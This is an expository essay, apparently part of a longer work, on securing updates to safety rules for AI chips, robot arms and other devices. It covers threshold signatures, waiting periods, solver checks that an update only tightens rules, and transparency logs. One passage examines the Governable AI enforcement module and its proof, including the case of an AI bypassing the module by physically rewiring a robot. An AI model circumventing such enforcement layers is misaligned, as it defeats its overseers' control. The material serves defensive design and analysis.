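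The concern that the power to update a chip's rules is also a power to shut it down dates back to the original proposal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, acknowledged that owners might have to install ever more restrictive rules. They proposed requiring a quorum of signers and giving owners a permanent right to return to a set of minimal rules. Davidad adds that the authorities must disclose their policies and must have no secret way to shut down an owner's chips. The design also includes a mechanism that can destroy a chip if someone tampers with it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, separate this mechanism from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

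These precautions protect against secret shutdowns and shutdowns by one party, but not against an open shutdown by enough signers. Any k signers can switch a machine off by signing a rule set that permits nothing, because that counts as a tightening update. Where licences expire, n − k + 1 signers can also do this by refusing to sign.

Licences suit chips in a data centre better than machines that move. If the robot arm stopped when its licence expired, attackers could use this to halt the plant, as with the expired statements in the previous section. An aircraft whose licence expired in flight would be in danger. After expiry, it would be enough for the arm to stop whenever anyone enters its workspace, as an arm behind a light curtain does, until a new licence arrives.

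### Rules that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset is a set of minimal rules that no later update can take away. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow a chip to run any computation, but only in a small cluster with a slow network connection. It might also permanently allow the chip to run certain models that the authorities once confirmed as safe. States could then accept majority voting more easily, because the outvoted side could keep using its computers for everything but the most powerful uses. Major states would probably still refuse to give up advanced AI research indefinitely.

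The signers cannot force anyone to repair a flaw in this permanent part. Rollback protection also does not apply to the baseline, because the chip must always be able to return to this one old version. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the baseline can therefore bring the flaw back at any time, on every chip of that type.

FlexHEG's baseline protects the chip's owner from the signers. A safety layer instead needs a minimum of protection that the signers cannot remove, such as a speed limit for a robot arm when anyone is within reach. A mistake in a permanent permission leaves a gap in protection, whereas a permanent prohibition that is too strict makes the machine less useful and sometimes more dangerous. A permanent prohibition should therefore be short, simple and almost certain to still be right in twenty years.

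Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This needs no special technology, because if updates are voluntary, owners will install only those that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet reasonable only if the rules start out very strict, for instance after a major accident. For most safety layers it would be a disaster, because rules that had been loosened too far could never be tightened again. Davidad wants updates that can irreversibly narrow the range of future policies. But conditions on future rules are hard to specify precisely. For example, no one has a technical test for whether a rule unfairly disadvantages a particular state.

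### Governable AI: separate signatures for the rules and the enforcer

Authority can also be divided by subject. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose that every command from an AI system pass through a rule enforcement module before it reaches a motor or a brake. The module runs on a separate controller, and only it can reach the machine's sensors and moving parts. Specialists in the field, such as traffic experts, write the rules in almost natural language, and engineers write the module that translates and enforces them.

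The policymakers sign the rules and the engineers sign the module, each group at its own terminal. Both terminals stay offline and are switched on only for signing. The private key never leaves a chip in a USB stick that the signer keeps. The controller checks the module's signature before starting it, and the module checks the signature and version number of new rules before loading them. The rules can optionally require M of N signatures.

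This arrangement lets a traffic authority change a rule without an engineer, and prevents people who write rules from damaging the code. But someone who steals the rules key can load rules that permit everything, and someone who steals the module key can load a module that ignores the rules, so either theft removes the protection. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 9.75%, almost twice the risk of a single key. Separating the keys improves security only if both are much safer than a single key would be, for example because engineers take the module key out of a safe only once a year, or if both signatures require a threshold of signers.

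Wang and colleagues prove that an AI system of unlimited intelligence cannot break their scheme, under stated assumptions. The proof runs as follows:

1. There is an adequate set of rules. For any command from the AI, the command that the module makes of it under these rules is acceptable.
2. Every public key belongs to exactly one private key, and two different files never have the same hash.
3. The signature check on the module succeeds, so the module that is running is the one the engineers signed.
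4. The signature check on the rules succeeds, so the rules in force are the adequate ones.
5. The module works exactly as designed, so every command that reaches the machine is acceptable.

The fourth step is valid only if the policymakers signed the adequate rules, but the first step assumes only that such rules exist, not that anyone has found and signed them. If the signers approve other rules, whether through ignorance, malice or a deception like the one at Bybit, the proof does not apply. It covers tampering with a signed file but not a malicious update with a valid signature.

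People can often write adequate rules for simple physical limits. One example in the paper caps the steering angle according to the car's speed, and a traffic expert and an engineer can both check it. Yet even professional standards have gaps. For example, the distance set for light curtains did not allow for a robot walking towards them. The rules also depend on sensor data, as with Tesla's rolling stop.

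For general-purpose AI the assumption is weaker still. Aarne and Petrie point out that misuse often depends on what somebody later does with a result, which a chip cannot detect from the computation. The module in Governable AI also accepts only deterministic rules, so it could not use the judge that scores emails for personal data in Ray's payments assistant. Wang and colleagues reply that rules need to cover only current and foreseeable risks, because people can update them. This is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on the people who sign the updates, and the proof assumes they can be trusted.

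The other weak assumption is that attackers use only software and networks. This may hold for an AI system in a guarded data centre, but a technician, a thief or a bribed cleaner can reach the controller of a car parked in the street or a robot arm in a factory. Attacking the Unitree Go2 took only a cable. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude an AI that uses a robot to solder its own connection to the motors, although an AI that controls a robot arm already has the tool to do this. A tamper-proof enclosure like the one in flexHEG would have to prevent such physical attacks, and its designers regard physical security as one of their hardest problems.

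The experiments don't test either assumption, and none of them included an attempt to get a bad rule signed. In one, a small language model from 2024 had to plan routes across grids without leaving the road. Without the module, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on the smallest grid and 10% on the largest. With the module, which rejected each forbidden step and prompted the model for another, it succeeded every time. Other tests confirmed that the controller refused altered files and that no other program could reach the motors.

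### Maker, operator, regulator or several states?

Today one party, usually the maker, signs most updates. The maker knows the code, has the equipment to test it and can repair a defect quickly. The drawback is that the maker can also loosen a rule itself, as Volkswagen and Tesla both did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition pushes AI companies to release models before they have properly assessed the risks, so government bodies may be better placed to insist on safety. The paper also warns that governments could use controls in AI chips to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

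The operator of a robot arm knows the site best and notices first when a rule doesn't suit it. The operator should be able to veto a change by withholding its signature, because no plant should have to run an arm under rules it believes are wrong for its floor plan. But the operator's signature alone should never be enough to weaken the safety rules, because the operator loses money whenever the arm stands still, and the worker who would be hit has no signing key.

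A regulator has no production targets, but it has few engineers for the thousands of products it supervises, and it depends on what makers tell it. As the Volkswagen case showed, its signature is useful only if the regulator, or a test laboratory on its behalf, examines the change directly.

For AI chips in rival countries, no national regulator is acceptable to all sides, so flexHEG considers approval by several states. If all of them must sign, no state can use the rules to pursue its own political aims. But the state with the highest tolerance for risk then decides how strict the rules can be, and adding more states is likely to raise that highest tolerance. If a majority is enough, it could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to demand enough votes for a veto. They put that number at n − k, where n is the total number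 of votes and k is the number needed for approval, but a veto takes n − k + 1. With five votes and k = 3, a state with two votes cannot block a change that has the other three.

Vetoes are most dangerous when the rules need repair. A state that discovered a flaw and used it to free its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign the correction, and would then be the only state not bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might keep key states from joining. Requiring approval from several states therefore makes sense only where distrust between them is the main problem. It would be far too slow for a change to a robot arm's braking distance.

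Counting signatures is also not enough if one party holds most of the keys. A maker with three of five keys can satisfy a 3-of-5 rule alone. It is better to require signatures from separate groups, which Petrie and Aarne allow for when they mention more complex approval logic. Suppose the arm's maker and an independent test laboratory hold three keys each, and an update that weakens the safety rules needs two signatures from each. With the probabilities used above, thieves get enough keys in 0.005% of years, and enough signers are reachable on 94.5% of days. If attackers also have a 1% chance of taking over the software that each group's signers share, the risk is still only about 0.03%, provided that the two groups use different software, compared with 1.1% for five signers using one program.

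### Emergencies and waiting periods

Davidad wants policies on AI chips to be updatable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that authorities could respond to a catastrophe while it unfolds. Delivering updates that quickly is easier than approving them, because nobody can read, test and discuss a new rule in ten minutes. If each of five signers independently has a 30% chance of responding in time, at least three will do so in only 16% of cases. An automated signer would always be available, but its key would have to be online, where it is easier to steal. A fast channel would also deliver a malicious update to every device before anyone noticed.

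A compulsory waiting period gives people time to notice and cancel a bad change. The device accepts the signatures, announces the change, and applies it only after, say, two weeks. Blockchain programmers call this delay a timelock. One might have saved Bybit if the wallet had carried out transfers at once but delayed any change to its own program. The signers would have noticed that their routine transfer had not gone through and that a change they had never heard of was pending. A delay only helps if somebody checks pending changes and somebody has the power to cancel them. Announcing changes publicly makes it more likely that somebody will check.

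Both needs can be met if speed depends on the direction of the change, provided the device can recognise it. A delay before a tightening update leaves people exposed to a known danger. A delay before a weakening update usually costs the operator only money. With three keys at the maker and three at the laboratory, the rules for the arm could look like this:

| Change | Signatures needed | Waiting period | Thieves get enough keys in a year |
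|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency restriction for 72 hours, tested in advance | Any 2 of 6 | None | 3.3% |
| Other tightening update | Any 3 of 6 | None | 0.22% |
| Weakening update | 2 of 3 from both groups | 14 days | 0.005% |
| New keys, thresholds or waiting periods | Any 5 of 6 | 30 days | 0.0002% |

The numbers are only an illustration, but their order matters. The emergency rule has the weakest protection because it can do the least harm. The signers choose from restrictions they tested in advance, such as half speed or a complete stop. The device adds the restriction to the current rules, so it cannot permit anything new. Thieves with two keys could halt production for three days. To prevent them from doing so indefinitely, the device should accept a second emergency restriction only after an ordinary approval.

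Any two keyholders should be able to cancel an update that weakens the safety rules while it is pending. If thieves steal two keys and misuse this power, the current rules stay in force. Cancelling a change of keys should take four keyholders, because otherwise a thief with two stolen keys could block every attempt to replace them.

Some updates that weaken a safety rule are urgent. In an earlier example, a limit on the arm's braking force made the arm more dangerous, but lifting the limit counts as weakening because it permits something new. The signers could stop the arm with an emergency restriction while the correction goes through its two-week wait, which would interrupt production but injure nobody. A hospital cannot as easily stop a machine it depends on, so the signers need to approve a safe fallback for such machines before the first emergency.

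Many updates tighten one rule and loosen another, so the whole update counts as weakening. Splitting them often helps. For example, the new scanner firmware takes 0.1 s longer, so it requires a protective distance of 1.46 m instead of 1.2 m. The maker can first send the larger distance as a tightening update, which takes effect immediately and is also safe with the old firmware. The slower firmware follows after the full waiting period.

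## How can a device tell a weaker rule from a stronger one?

A device can accept tightening updates quickly and hold back weakening ones only if it can tell them apart. It has to compare the new rules with the ones it already enforces rather than rely on a label in the update, because an attacker would label every update as tightening.

An update tightens the rules if it blocks at least one more action and permits none that the old rules blocked. In terms of the loss defined earlier, S′ \ S must be empty. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a system does not record who wrote each rule, the only updates it can safely accept from a partly trusted party are those that keep every forbidden action forbidden.

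### Searching for one newly permitted action

The device can't try every possible action, because quantities such as distance and speed can take infinitely many values. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") can often settle the question without trying them. This is a program that takes a logical formula about numbers, text or other data, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. To test an update, the solver gets the formula

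new(x) ∧ ¬old(x)

which is true if the new rules permit an action x and the old rules do not. If the solver finds such an x, the update weakens the rules, and the signers have a concrete example to examine. If it proves that there is none, the update permits nothing new. A second search, with the old and new rules exchanged, shows whether the update blocks anything more.

| Does the update permit something new? | Does it block something more? | Kind of update |
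|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Tightening |
| No | No | Same meaning in different words |
| Yes | No | Weakening |
| Yes | Yes | Weakening, with some rules tightened |
| The solver gives up | Either | Treat as weakening |

Suppose two rules limit the robot arm's speed v according to the distance d to the nearest person:

1. If d is less than 0.5 m, v must be zero.
2. If d is less than 1.2 m, v must be at most 0.3 m/s.

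An update raises the distance in rule 1 to 0.6 m and lowers the speed in rule 2 to 0.25 m/s. To permit anything new, it would have to allow a combination of distance and speed that breaks an old rule. The arm would break the old rule 1 by moving with someone closer than 0.5 m, but the new rule 1 forbids any movement with someone closer than 0.6 m. It would break the old rule 2 by exceeding 0.3 m/s with someone closer than 1.2 m, but the new rule 2 allows only 0.25 m/s there. The update therefore permits nothing new. It also blocks some combinations that the old rules permitted, such as 0.2 m/s at 0.55 m, so it is a tightening update. This argument covers every distance and speed, which no number of test runs could do.

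Another update lowers the speed in rule 2 to 0.1 m/s but also shortens the distance in that rule to 1.0 m. The solver might return d = 1.1 m and v = 0.8 m/s, which the old rules block and the new ones permit. The update therefore weakens the rules, even though the arm now moves more slowly when somebody is between 0.5 and 1.0 m away.

### Why comparing the text fails

Comparing the wording of the rules would be simpler, but it gives wrong answers because adding a condition weakens a prohibition and tightens a permission. Suppose somebody changes rule 1 so that it forbids movement only if d is less than 0.5 m and v is more than 0.1 m/s. The new text adds a condition and deletes nothing, but it allows the arm to move at 0.1 m/s towards somebody 10 cm away.

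A device also can't tell whether a rule has become weaker by checking whether a number went up or down. Raising v_h, the assumed walking speed, lowers the arm's speed limit, but raising a, the arm's assumed deceleration, increases it. If an update doubles a from 2.5 to 5 m/s², the speed limit at 0.6 m rises from 0.41 to 0.69 m/s.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, compares two versions of a rule for a message queue. The first lets anyone send a message if it comes from a particular source. The second adds "ForAllValues" to the condition, which makes the rule weaker, although it sounds stricter, because the source then has to match only if the request names one. Anyone can write to the queue by sending a request that names no source. A robot's rules can contain the same mistake. The rule "Full speed is permitted if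 every measured distance is above 1.2 m" also permits full speed when the scanner has failed and measures nothing.

### Amazon's check for new access

Backes and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses to compare rules by their meaning. AWS customers write policies that determine who may do what with their data and computers. Each statement in a policy allows or denies certain requests. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova translates the policies into formulas and runs several solvers on them at once.

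In one example, the first policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. The second lets everybody read the whole course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova shows that the second policy is more permissive, although its explicit prohibition makes it look careful. It permits everything the first one does and also lets strangers read the answers.

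AWS has offered customers an automated comparison of access policies since November 2023, when it announced the service in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). The customer submits the existing policy and the updated one. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, "pass" means that the update allows no new access, while "fail" means only that it might. The check can therefore delay a harmless update, but it should never pass one that weakens the policy. A safety layer also needs to reject an update when it can't rule out that the update weakens a rule.

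AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets people start and stop only virtual machines that carry their own name. The new policy omits this condition, so it fails the check. Developers can run the check automatically on every proposed change. They can also compare the change with a fixed reference policy that sets the most access any policy may grant.

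A safety layer would benefit from comparing each update with both the previous version and a fixed reference. Suppose the signers approve ten weakening updates over several years, each of which moves the arm's stopping line 3 cm closer to the person. Each change is small compared with the previous version, but together they move the line 30 cm. A check against a fixed reference would stop the series once the total change reached the limit.

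AWS policies can contain text patterns in which an asterisk stands for any characters. These patterns make the comparison PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the policies grow. Such cases are rare in practice, and Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if its solvers run out of time or a policy contains something it can't handle. Two general-purpose solvers failed even on a comparison of two short patterns, so Amazon built a third solver for problems of this kind. Zelkova now handles over a billion solver queries a day, according to the abstract of a talk entitled *Zelkova*.

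The guarantee applies only to AWS's policy language, which has no loops or arithmetic. The two rules on speed and distance only compare numbers, which the language supports. The full formula for the arm's maximum permissible speed could not be written in it, because the formula contains products and a square root.

Comparing single policies can also miss what several policies permit together. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, describe a folder of photos that belongs to one account. The folder's policy grants access to a second account, whose own policy passes the permission on to one of its users. The user needs both policies to get in. Analysing each policy separately and combining the answers would wrongly predict a refusal, so AWS built a further tool that models how policies interact. The robot arm could have a similar problem if one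 file contains its speed limits and another lists the operating modes in which they apply. The device has to compare the complete old rules with the complete new ones, including how the files work together.

### Cedar, a language designed for comparison

Cedar is a newer, open-source policy language from Amazon. Its designers restricted it so that every policy can be translated exactly into a formula that a solver can handle. In June 2025 AWS released analysis tools for it, including a compiler that does this translation and a program that compares two sets of policies. When a property does not hold, the tools can return a counterexample (Cedar, 2025). A signer can judge an example such as "this user may now delete this file" more easily than a bare "fail".

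Amazon has also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the translation is correct. Without such a proof, a translation error could make the result wrong for the original rules even if the solver worked correctly.

A payments assistant could use Cedar for many of its rules. But a Cedar policy decides one request at a time, so to enforce the daily cap, the assistant's gate would have to add up the day's transfers and supply the total with each request. The comparison would show that raising the cap from €500 to €50,000 weakens the rules, but it would not reveal an error in the program that adds up the transfers.

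### Sending a proof with the update

A small device may not have enough memory to run a solver. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the sender finds a proof that the program obeys the device's safety rule and attaches it to the program. The device works out for itself what the proof has to show, then checks every step. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The device has to trust its own checker, but it doesn't need to trust the sender or the sender's solver, because a false proof fails the check.

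For a tightening update, the device would build the formula new(x) ∧ ¬old(x) from the rules it already enforces and the rules it has received. The attached proof would have to show that no x makes this formula true.

*Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification* (Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, University of Trento, 2026) applies a related idea to SUIT, the update format for small devices. It adds two parts to the signed manifest. The first lists all the software components in the update. The device looks them up in a database of known vulnerabilities and refuses the update if any component has one. The second is a behavioural certificate, a list of properties with a proof of each. The device also refuses the update if any proof fails.

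The paper works out three kinds of property:

- **Correct configuration:** the settings satisfy a given formula. In the paper's example, the memory areas of separate virtual machines must not overlap.
- **Unchanged control flow:** the new program has the same pattern of branches and calls as the old one.
- **Preserved control flow:** the new program keeps all the old paths but may add others.

The team tested a prototype on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small computer with 2 GB of working memory. The ten test manifests contained proofs about memory areas and unchanged control flow. Checking each manifest's proofs took 5.9 to 341 seconds. The largest manifest needed 3,970 MB of memory, almost twice what the board has. The team left out another proof, 104 MB long, because the board could not check it within ten minutes. Even the smallest manifest, at 304 KB, would be too big for a scanner with a few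 tens of kilobytes of memory. Such a device could send the proofs to a server for checking, but it would then have to trust the server.

Proofs about control flow would not have detected the change that made the robot arm brake too late. Tacchella and colleagues themselves show that two programs with the same control flow can behave differently. In their example, one program prints a personal greeting if the user supplies at least one argument, and a revised version prints it only if the user supplies exactly one. Both versions have the same pattern of branches. Changing "brake below 1.2 m" to "brake below 0.6 m" also leaves that pattern the same.

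Proofs about configuration are more promising for a safety layer. For example, a formula could require v_h to be at least 1.6 m/s. Such proofs may also be small. Proofs for four to sixteen memory areas took up 15 to 111 KB, while proofs for control flow took up 418 KB to 104 MB.

The Trento design gives up part of the independence that proof-carrying code offers, because the device again relies on a signature. A dishonest maker could attach correct proofs that have nothing to do with the update, so a second party has to repeat the proofs and sign them with a separate key. An attacker then has to compromise two parties. The device could avoid relying on that second signature for a short rules file by constructing the formula itself, but this is much harder for a compiled program because the device would first have to reconstruct the program's control flow.

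### What the comparison cannot cover

Comparing rules does not check sensors or calibration. In the solver's formula, d is just a number, and the solver cannot check whether the scanner measures it correctly or in time. The slower scanner firmware and the wrongly recorded tool length from the first section leave the rules unchanged, so the solver finds no difference in either case.

Devices should treat changes to firmware, calibration or the checker's code as weakening the safety rules unless separate evidence shows they are safe. Changes to the comparison program need the strictest approval, because anyone who can replace that program can make every later update appear to tighten the rules.

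Comparing policies also takes more computation as the rule language becomes richer, and eventually becomes impossible. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can decide in every case whether a policy is trivial. Comparing two policies is at least as hard, because comparing a policy with one that permits everything and one that permits nothing would show whether it is trivial. The question is decidable for rules such as daily caps and permanent revocation, because their counters only go up. The analysis of a cap needs to follow only one recipient, however many the assistant pays.

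Geometry makes rules for robots harder to compare. The position of a robot's hand depends on the sines and cosines of its arm's joint angles, and no known method decides all formulas of this kind exactly. A maker can avoid the problem by writing the rules in terms of distance and speed and leaving the geometry to a separate program. The device can then compare the rules, but the comparison doesn't check the program that calculates the distance.

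Solvers can analyse some small neural networks, but not one the size of a language model. The judge that scores emails for personal data contains no written rule to translate into a short formula. If the judge stays the same, a solver can still compare the scores at which the gate starts blocking emails. Lowering that threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 tightens the rule. If the maker retrains the judge, the practical test is to run both versions on many emails and look for any that the old version blocked and the new one lets through. One such email proves that the update weakens the protection, but finding none does not prove that the protection is at least as strong as before.

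### When stricter rules cause harm

An update that permits nothing new can still cause an injury, as with the limit on the arm's braking force. Two sensible prohibitions can also be dangerous together. Suppose a driverless bus must not drive when its camera has failed, and an update adds that it must not stop in a tunnel. The update only adds a prohibition, so it passes the tightening test. But if the camera fails in a tunnel, the bus is forbidden both to drive and to stop. Its next action depends on how its software handles a conflict that the programmers probably never considered.

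Installing an update can itself be dangerous. If an update extends a no-fly zone to cover the place where a drone is flying, the drone is suddenly in forbidden airspace. A safety layer that responded by switching off the motors would make it fall. The new rules need to include a permitted way out, or the drone must wait until it has landed to install them.

A second test can catch some of these problems. The signers list actions that must always remain possible, such as braking at full force, and the solver searches for one that the new rules block. If M stands for everything on this list, and S and S′ for everything that the old and new rules permit, the update has to satisfy

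M ⊆ S′ ⊆ S

The right-hand part is the tightening test, and the left-hand part protects the necessary actions. Amazon already uses both kinds of limit. Backes and colleagues report that one of its security services uses Zelkova to check that a customer's policy grants the permissions the service needs. AWS also suggests using the Cedar tools to check whether a new policy accidentally denies all access.

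Whether the bus should drive or stop depends on the situation, so a fixed list would not work. Instead, the solver has to search for a situation in which the rules block every action. With two yes-or-no conditions, it immediately finds the case of a failed camera in the tunnel. For a moving robot the search is much harder, because a command that is permitted now can lead to a state in which every command is forbidden.

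An update that fails this second test should need the same signatures and two-week wait as one that weakens the rules. If it got the quick approval intended for tightening updates, thieves with three of the six keys in the previous section's example could forbid hard braking on every arm at once, with no waiting period.

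## How can outsiders check what was changed?

The comparison of old and new rules runs inside the device or on the signers' computers. Workers beside the robot arm, insurers and accident investigators don't see the comparison or the files, so they have to rely on the maker's account of an update. To check it themselves, they need a full record of the change, assurance that nobody has since rewritten that record, and evidence that the arm is running the file described in it.

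### What an audit record has to contain

Suppose the maker wants to lower the margin C from 0.10 to 0.08 m because a new scanner locates people more precisely. The protective distance falls from 1.20 to 1.18 m, so this is a weakening update, though perhaps a harmless one. To judge it, an outsider needs the following:

| Part of the record | In this example | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
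| Old and new rules | C falls from 0.10 to 0.08 m; nothing else changes | Compare the two files, by eye or with a solver |
| Reason | The new scanner is more precise | See whether the test results support it |
| Proposer and approvers | One engineer; two keyholders at the maker and two at the test laboratory | Verify the signatures |
| Test evidence | The scanner's measured errors, including the worst ones | Repeat some of the measurements |
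| Hash of the installed file | The hash of the complete settings file | Compute it from the published file |
| Devices | Serial numbers of the arms that run the file | Ask the arms for a signed statement |

The record should include the old rules because someone who sees only the new file would find 0.08 m as plausible as 0.10 m. The stated reason for a change is useful even when it is false. If Volkswagen had been required to publish the old and new conditions for switching off the emissions controls alongside its claim that the 2014 update was an improvement, any engineer could have seen the contradiction.

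Google's *Clarify your verifiable system design*, a questionnaire for people who plan such records, asks what to log, who relies on it and who will verify it. According to Google, each entry in its own log of Android apps contains the hash of an app file, the type of hash, and the app's package name and version number. These details help to expose a counterfeit, but they do not show whether a new version is safer than the old one. A log of safety updates could keep its entries just as short by storing only the hash of each full record, with the record published alongside.

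### Why the maker's own log is weak evidence

A maker that keeps the only copy of its update log can alter an entry, delete it or add one with an earlier date. Signatures don't prevent this, because the maker holds the key and can sign the revised version too. Manufacturers have tampered with evidence before. Volkswagen's guilty plea in 2017 included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents about its emissions fraud. After an accident, even an honest maker cannot prove that it left its log alone.

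A transparency log is a public, append-only record. Readers can detect any later deletion or change by comparing one short value, so they don't have to keep and compare copies of the whole log, which few customers would bother to do. The maker can run the log itself because readers can check its work.

### A hash tree with eight entries

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure in which every hash covers the two hashes below it. Take a log with eight update records. H(1) is the hash of record 1, and H(1–2) is the hash of H(1) and H(2) joined together. The tree has four levels:

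- H(1), H(2), and so on up to H(8)
- H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8)
- H(1–4), H(5–8)
- H(1–8), the root hash

The log's operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the root hash and the number of entries. Changing a single character in any record changes that record's hash and every hash above it, including the root.

To check whether record 3 is in the log, a robot arm that receives it needs only three other hashes: H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8).

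1. The arm computes H(3) from the record.
2. It combines H(3) with H(4) to get H(3–4).
3. It combines H(1–2) with H(3–4) to get H(1–4).
4. It combines H(1–4) with H(5–8), and compares the result with the root hash in the checkpoint.

If the root computed from the record and the supplied hashes matches the log's root, the record is in the log, because nobody can feasibly find a different record that leads to the same root. The supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for 2²⁰ entries, or a little over a million. Google replaced its first log of Android apps in the third quarter of 2026 and archived it with 1,797,152 entries. A proof for that log takes up to 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes.

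A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose a reader kept the root hash from when the log had six entries, which was the hash of H(1–4) and H(5–6). The operator later supplies H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). The reader checks that combining H(1–4) with H(5–6) gives the old root. The reader then combines H(5–6) with H(7–8) and checks that joining H(1–4) to the result gives the new root. If the operator had altered record 3 in the meantime, H(1–4) would have changed, and no set of hashes could pass both checks.

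Consistency proofs work only within one tree, so when an operator starts a new log, as Google did, people who rely on entries in the old log need its final root hash. Google still publishes the final root hash of its old log.

### How one log can show two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, sending one with the weakened settings file only to the plant under attack and one without it to everybody else. Each tree has valid checkpoints, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so no reader notices the difference unless readers of the two trees compare root hashes.

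Independent witnesses make this comparison routine. For the robot arm, they might be a test laboratory, an insurer, a trade union and two universities. Each runs a small program that does the following:

1. It stores the latest checkpoint it has accepted from the log.
2. It fetches a new checkpoint and a consistency proof.
3. If the proof is correct, it adds its own signature, usually with the time, and replaces the stored checkpoint.
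4. If the proof fails, it refuses to sign and raises an alarm.

The arm accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness that has signed a checkpoint from one tree will not sign a conflicting checkpoint from the other, because there is no valid consistency proof between the two checkpoints.

If the arm requires signatures from k of n witnesses, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, and an attacker who wants to show two histories has to corrupt all the shared members. With 3 of 5 witnesses, one corrupt witness can be enough, while with 4 of 5 the attacker needs three. With 2 of 5, the attacker doesn't need any, because two honest witnesses could sign one tree while two others sign the second.

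Witnesses check only that new records are added to the log without changing or removing old ones. They don't check what the records say and would sign a log full of dangerous updates, so someone else has to read the records.

### From source code to the running device

Even a perfect log shows only that somebody published a hash. Outsiders need two more checks to connect that hash to the source code they can read and to the software running on the machine in the plant.

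Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a file was compiled from the published source. Compiling the same program twice can produce different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name. Developers of a reproducible build remove such differences and specify the exact tools, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file with the same hash. This check would have exposed the altered updates at SolarWinds, because a separate build from the reviewed source would have had a different hash. According to davek, in *Binaries Under Doormats*, the messaging service Signal lets users check its Android app this way, but Apple's system makes it impossible to check Signal's iPhone app.

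Rules and settings are easier to check than programs. If a robot arm loads a text file with ten numbers, people can read the exact file it enforces without compiling anything.

A reproducible build does not reveal malicious code in the source. Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design*, a worked example for device makers, lists the threat of an insider who cannot sign firmware but secretly changes the source code. To counter this, it proposes enforced code review and an audit of code changes.

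Attestation covers the last step, from the published file to the device. It is a signed statement by the device's hardware of which software it is running. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. During start-up, each program computes the hash of the next one before running it, and passes the hash to a security chip.
2. The chip combines these hashes into one value, which software cannot reset without restarting the device.
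3. The customer's computer sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the combined value and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
5. The computer verifies the signature and compares the value with the software in the log.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an answer the chip gave before the attack. The start-up program also has to hash the settings file. Otherwise, the arm could pass the check with genuine firmware while using a shortened protective distance. Like secure boot, this procedure checks software only at start-up, so it would not have detected TRITON.

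Attackers can exploit any link that is missing:

| What is missing | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | Add code during the build. The source looks clean, and the log and the device agree on the malicious file. |
| The log | Sign a special version for one plant while everybody else inspects the ordinary one. |
| Witnesses | Show that plant a separate log that contains the special version. |
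| Attestation | Publish a harmless file and install a different one through a cable. |
| Readers | Publish the weaker rules openly and wait for them to take effect. |

### Web certificates: a log with motivated readers

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. A browser connecting to a website relies on a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to that site. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google's domains, and somebody used one to spy on people in Iran. Certificate Transparency exposes such certificates by having authorities record the ones they issue in public logs. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have refused new certificates without evidence of logging. This evidence is usually a log's signed promise to add the certificate soon, which is weaker than an inclusion proof.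 Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits the system with greatly reducing wrongly issued certificates but gives no figures.

Domain owners are the natural people to check the logs because they know which certificates they ordered. A program can search the logs for a domain and report any certificates the owner didn't order. Safety updates have no equally simple test. An insurer can't tell from the hash of a new settings file what changed, and even with both the old and new files it has to judge whether 0.08 m is enough. Makers therefore need to publish the result of the rule comparison in a form that a plant's safety officer can understand, such as a distance and speed that the old rules blocked and the new ones permit.

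### Google's logs for Pixel phones and Android

Google has logged the operating system images of its Pixel phones since October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes the main threat as an attacker who alters an image and signs it with Google's key. Adding an entry to the log is a separate process from signing, so an attacker can't log an altered image with a stolen signing key alone.

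The separation addresses a current kind of attack. The Hacker News reports that attackers recently put a back door into the Windows installers of DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program. The installers came from the developers' own website and had valid signatures. A log that the attackers couldn't write to would have helped. At SolarWinds, the intruders altered the software before the company signed it, so the ordinary release process would probably have logged the malicious version too.

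In 2026 Google extended logging to its own Android apps and to the parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* states that every such app released after 1 May 2026 will have a log entry. It calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because software that Google never meant to release can still have a valid signature if it was signed with a stolen key or by an insider, or if it is an internal test version. In Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*, a Google engineer said the company is working to include other developers' software.

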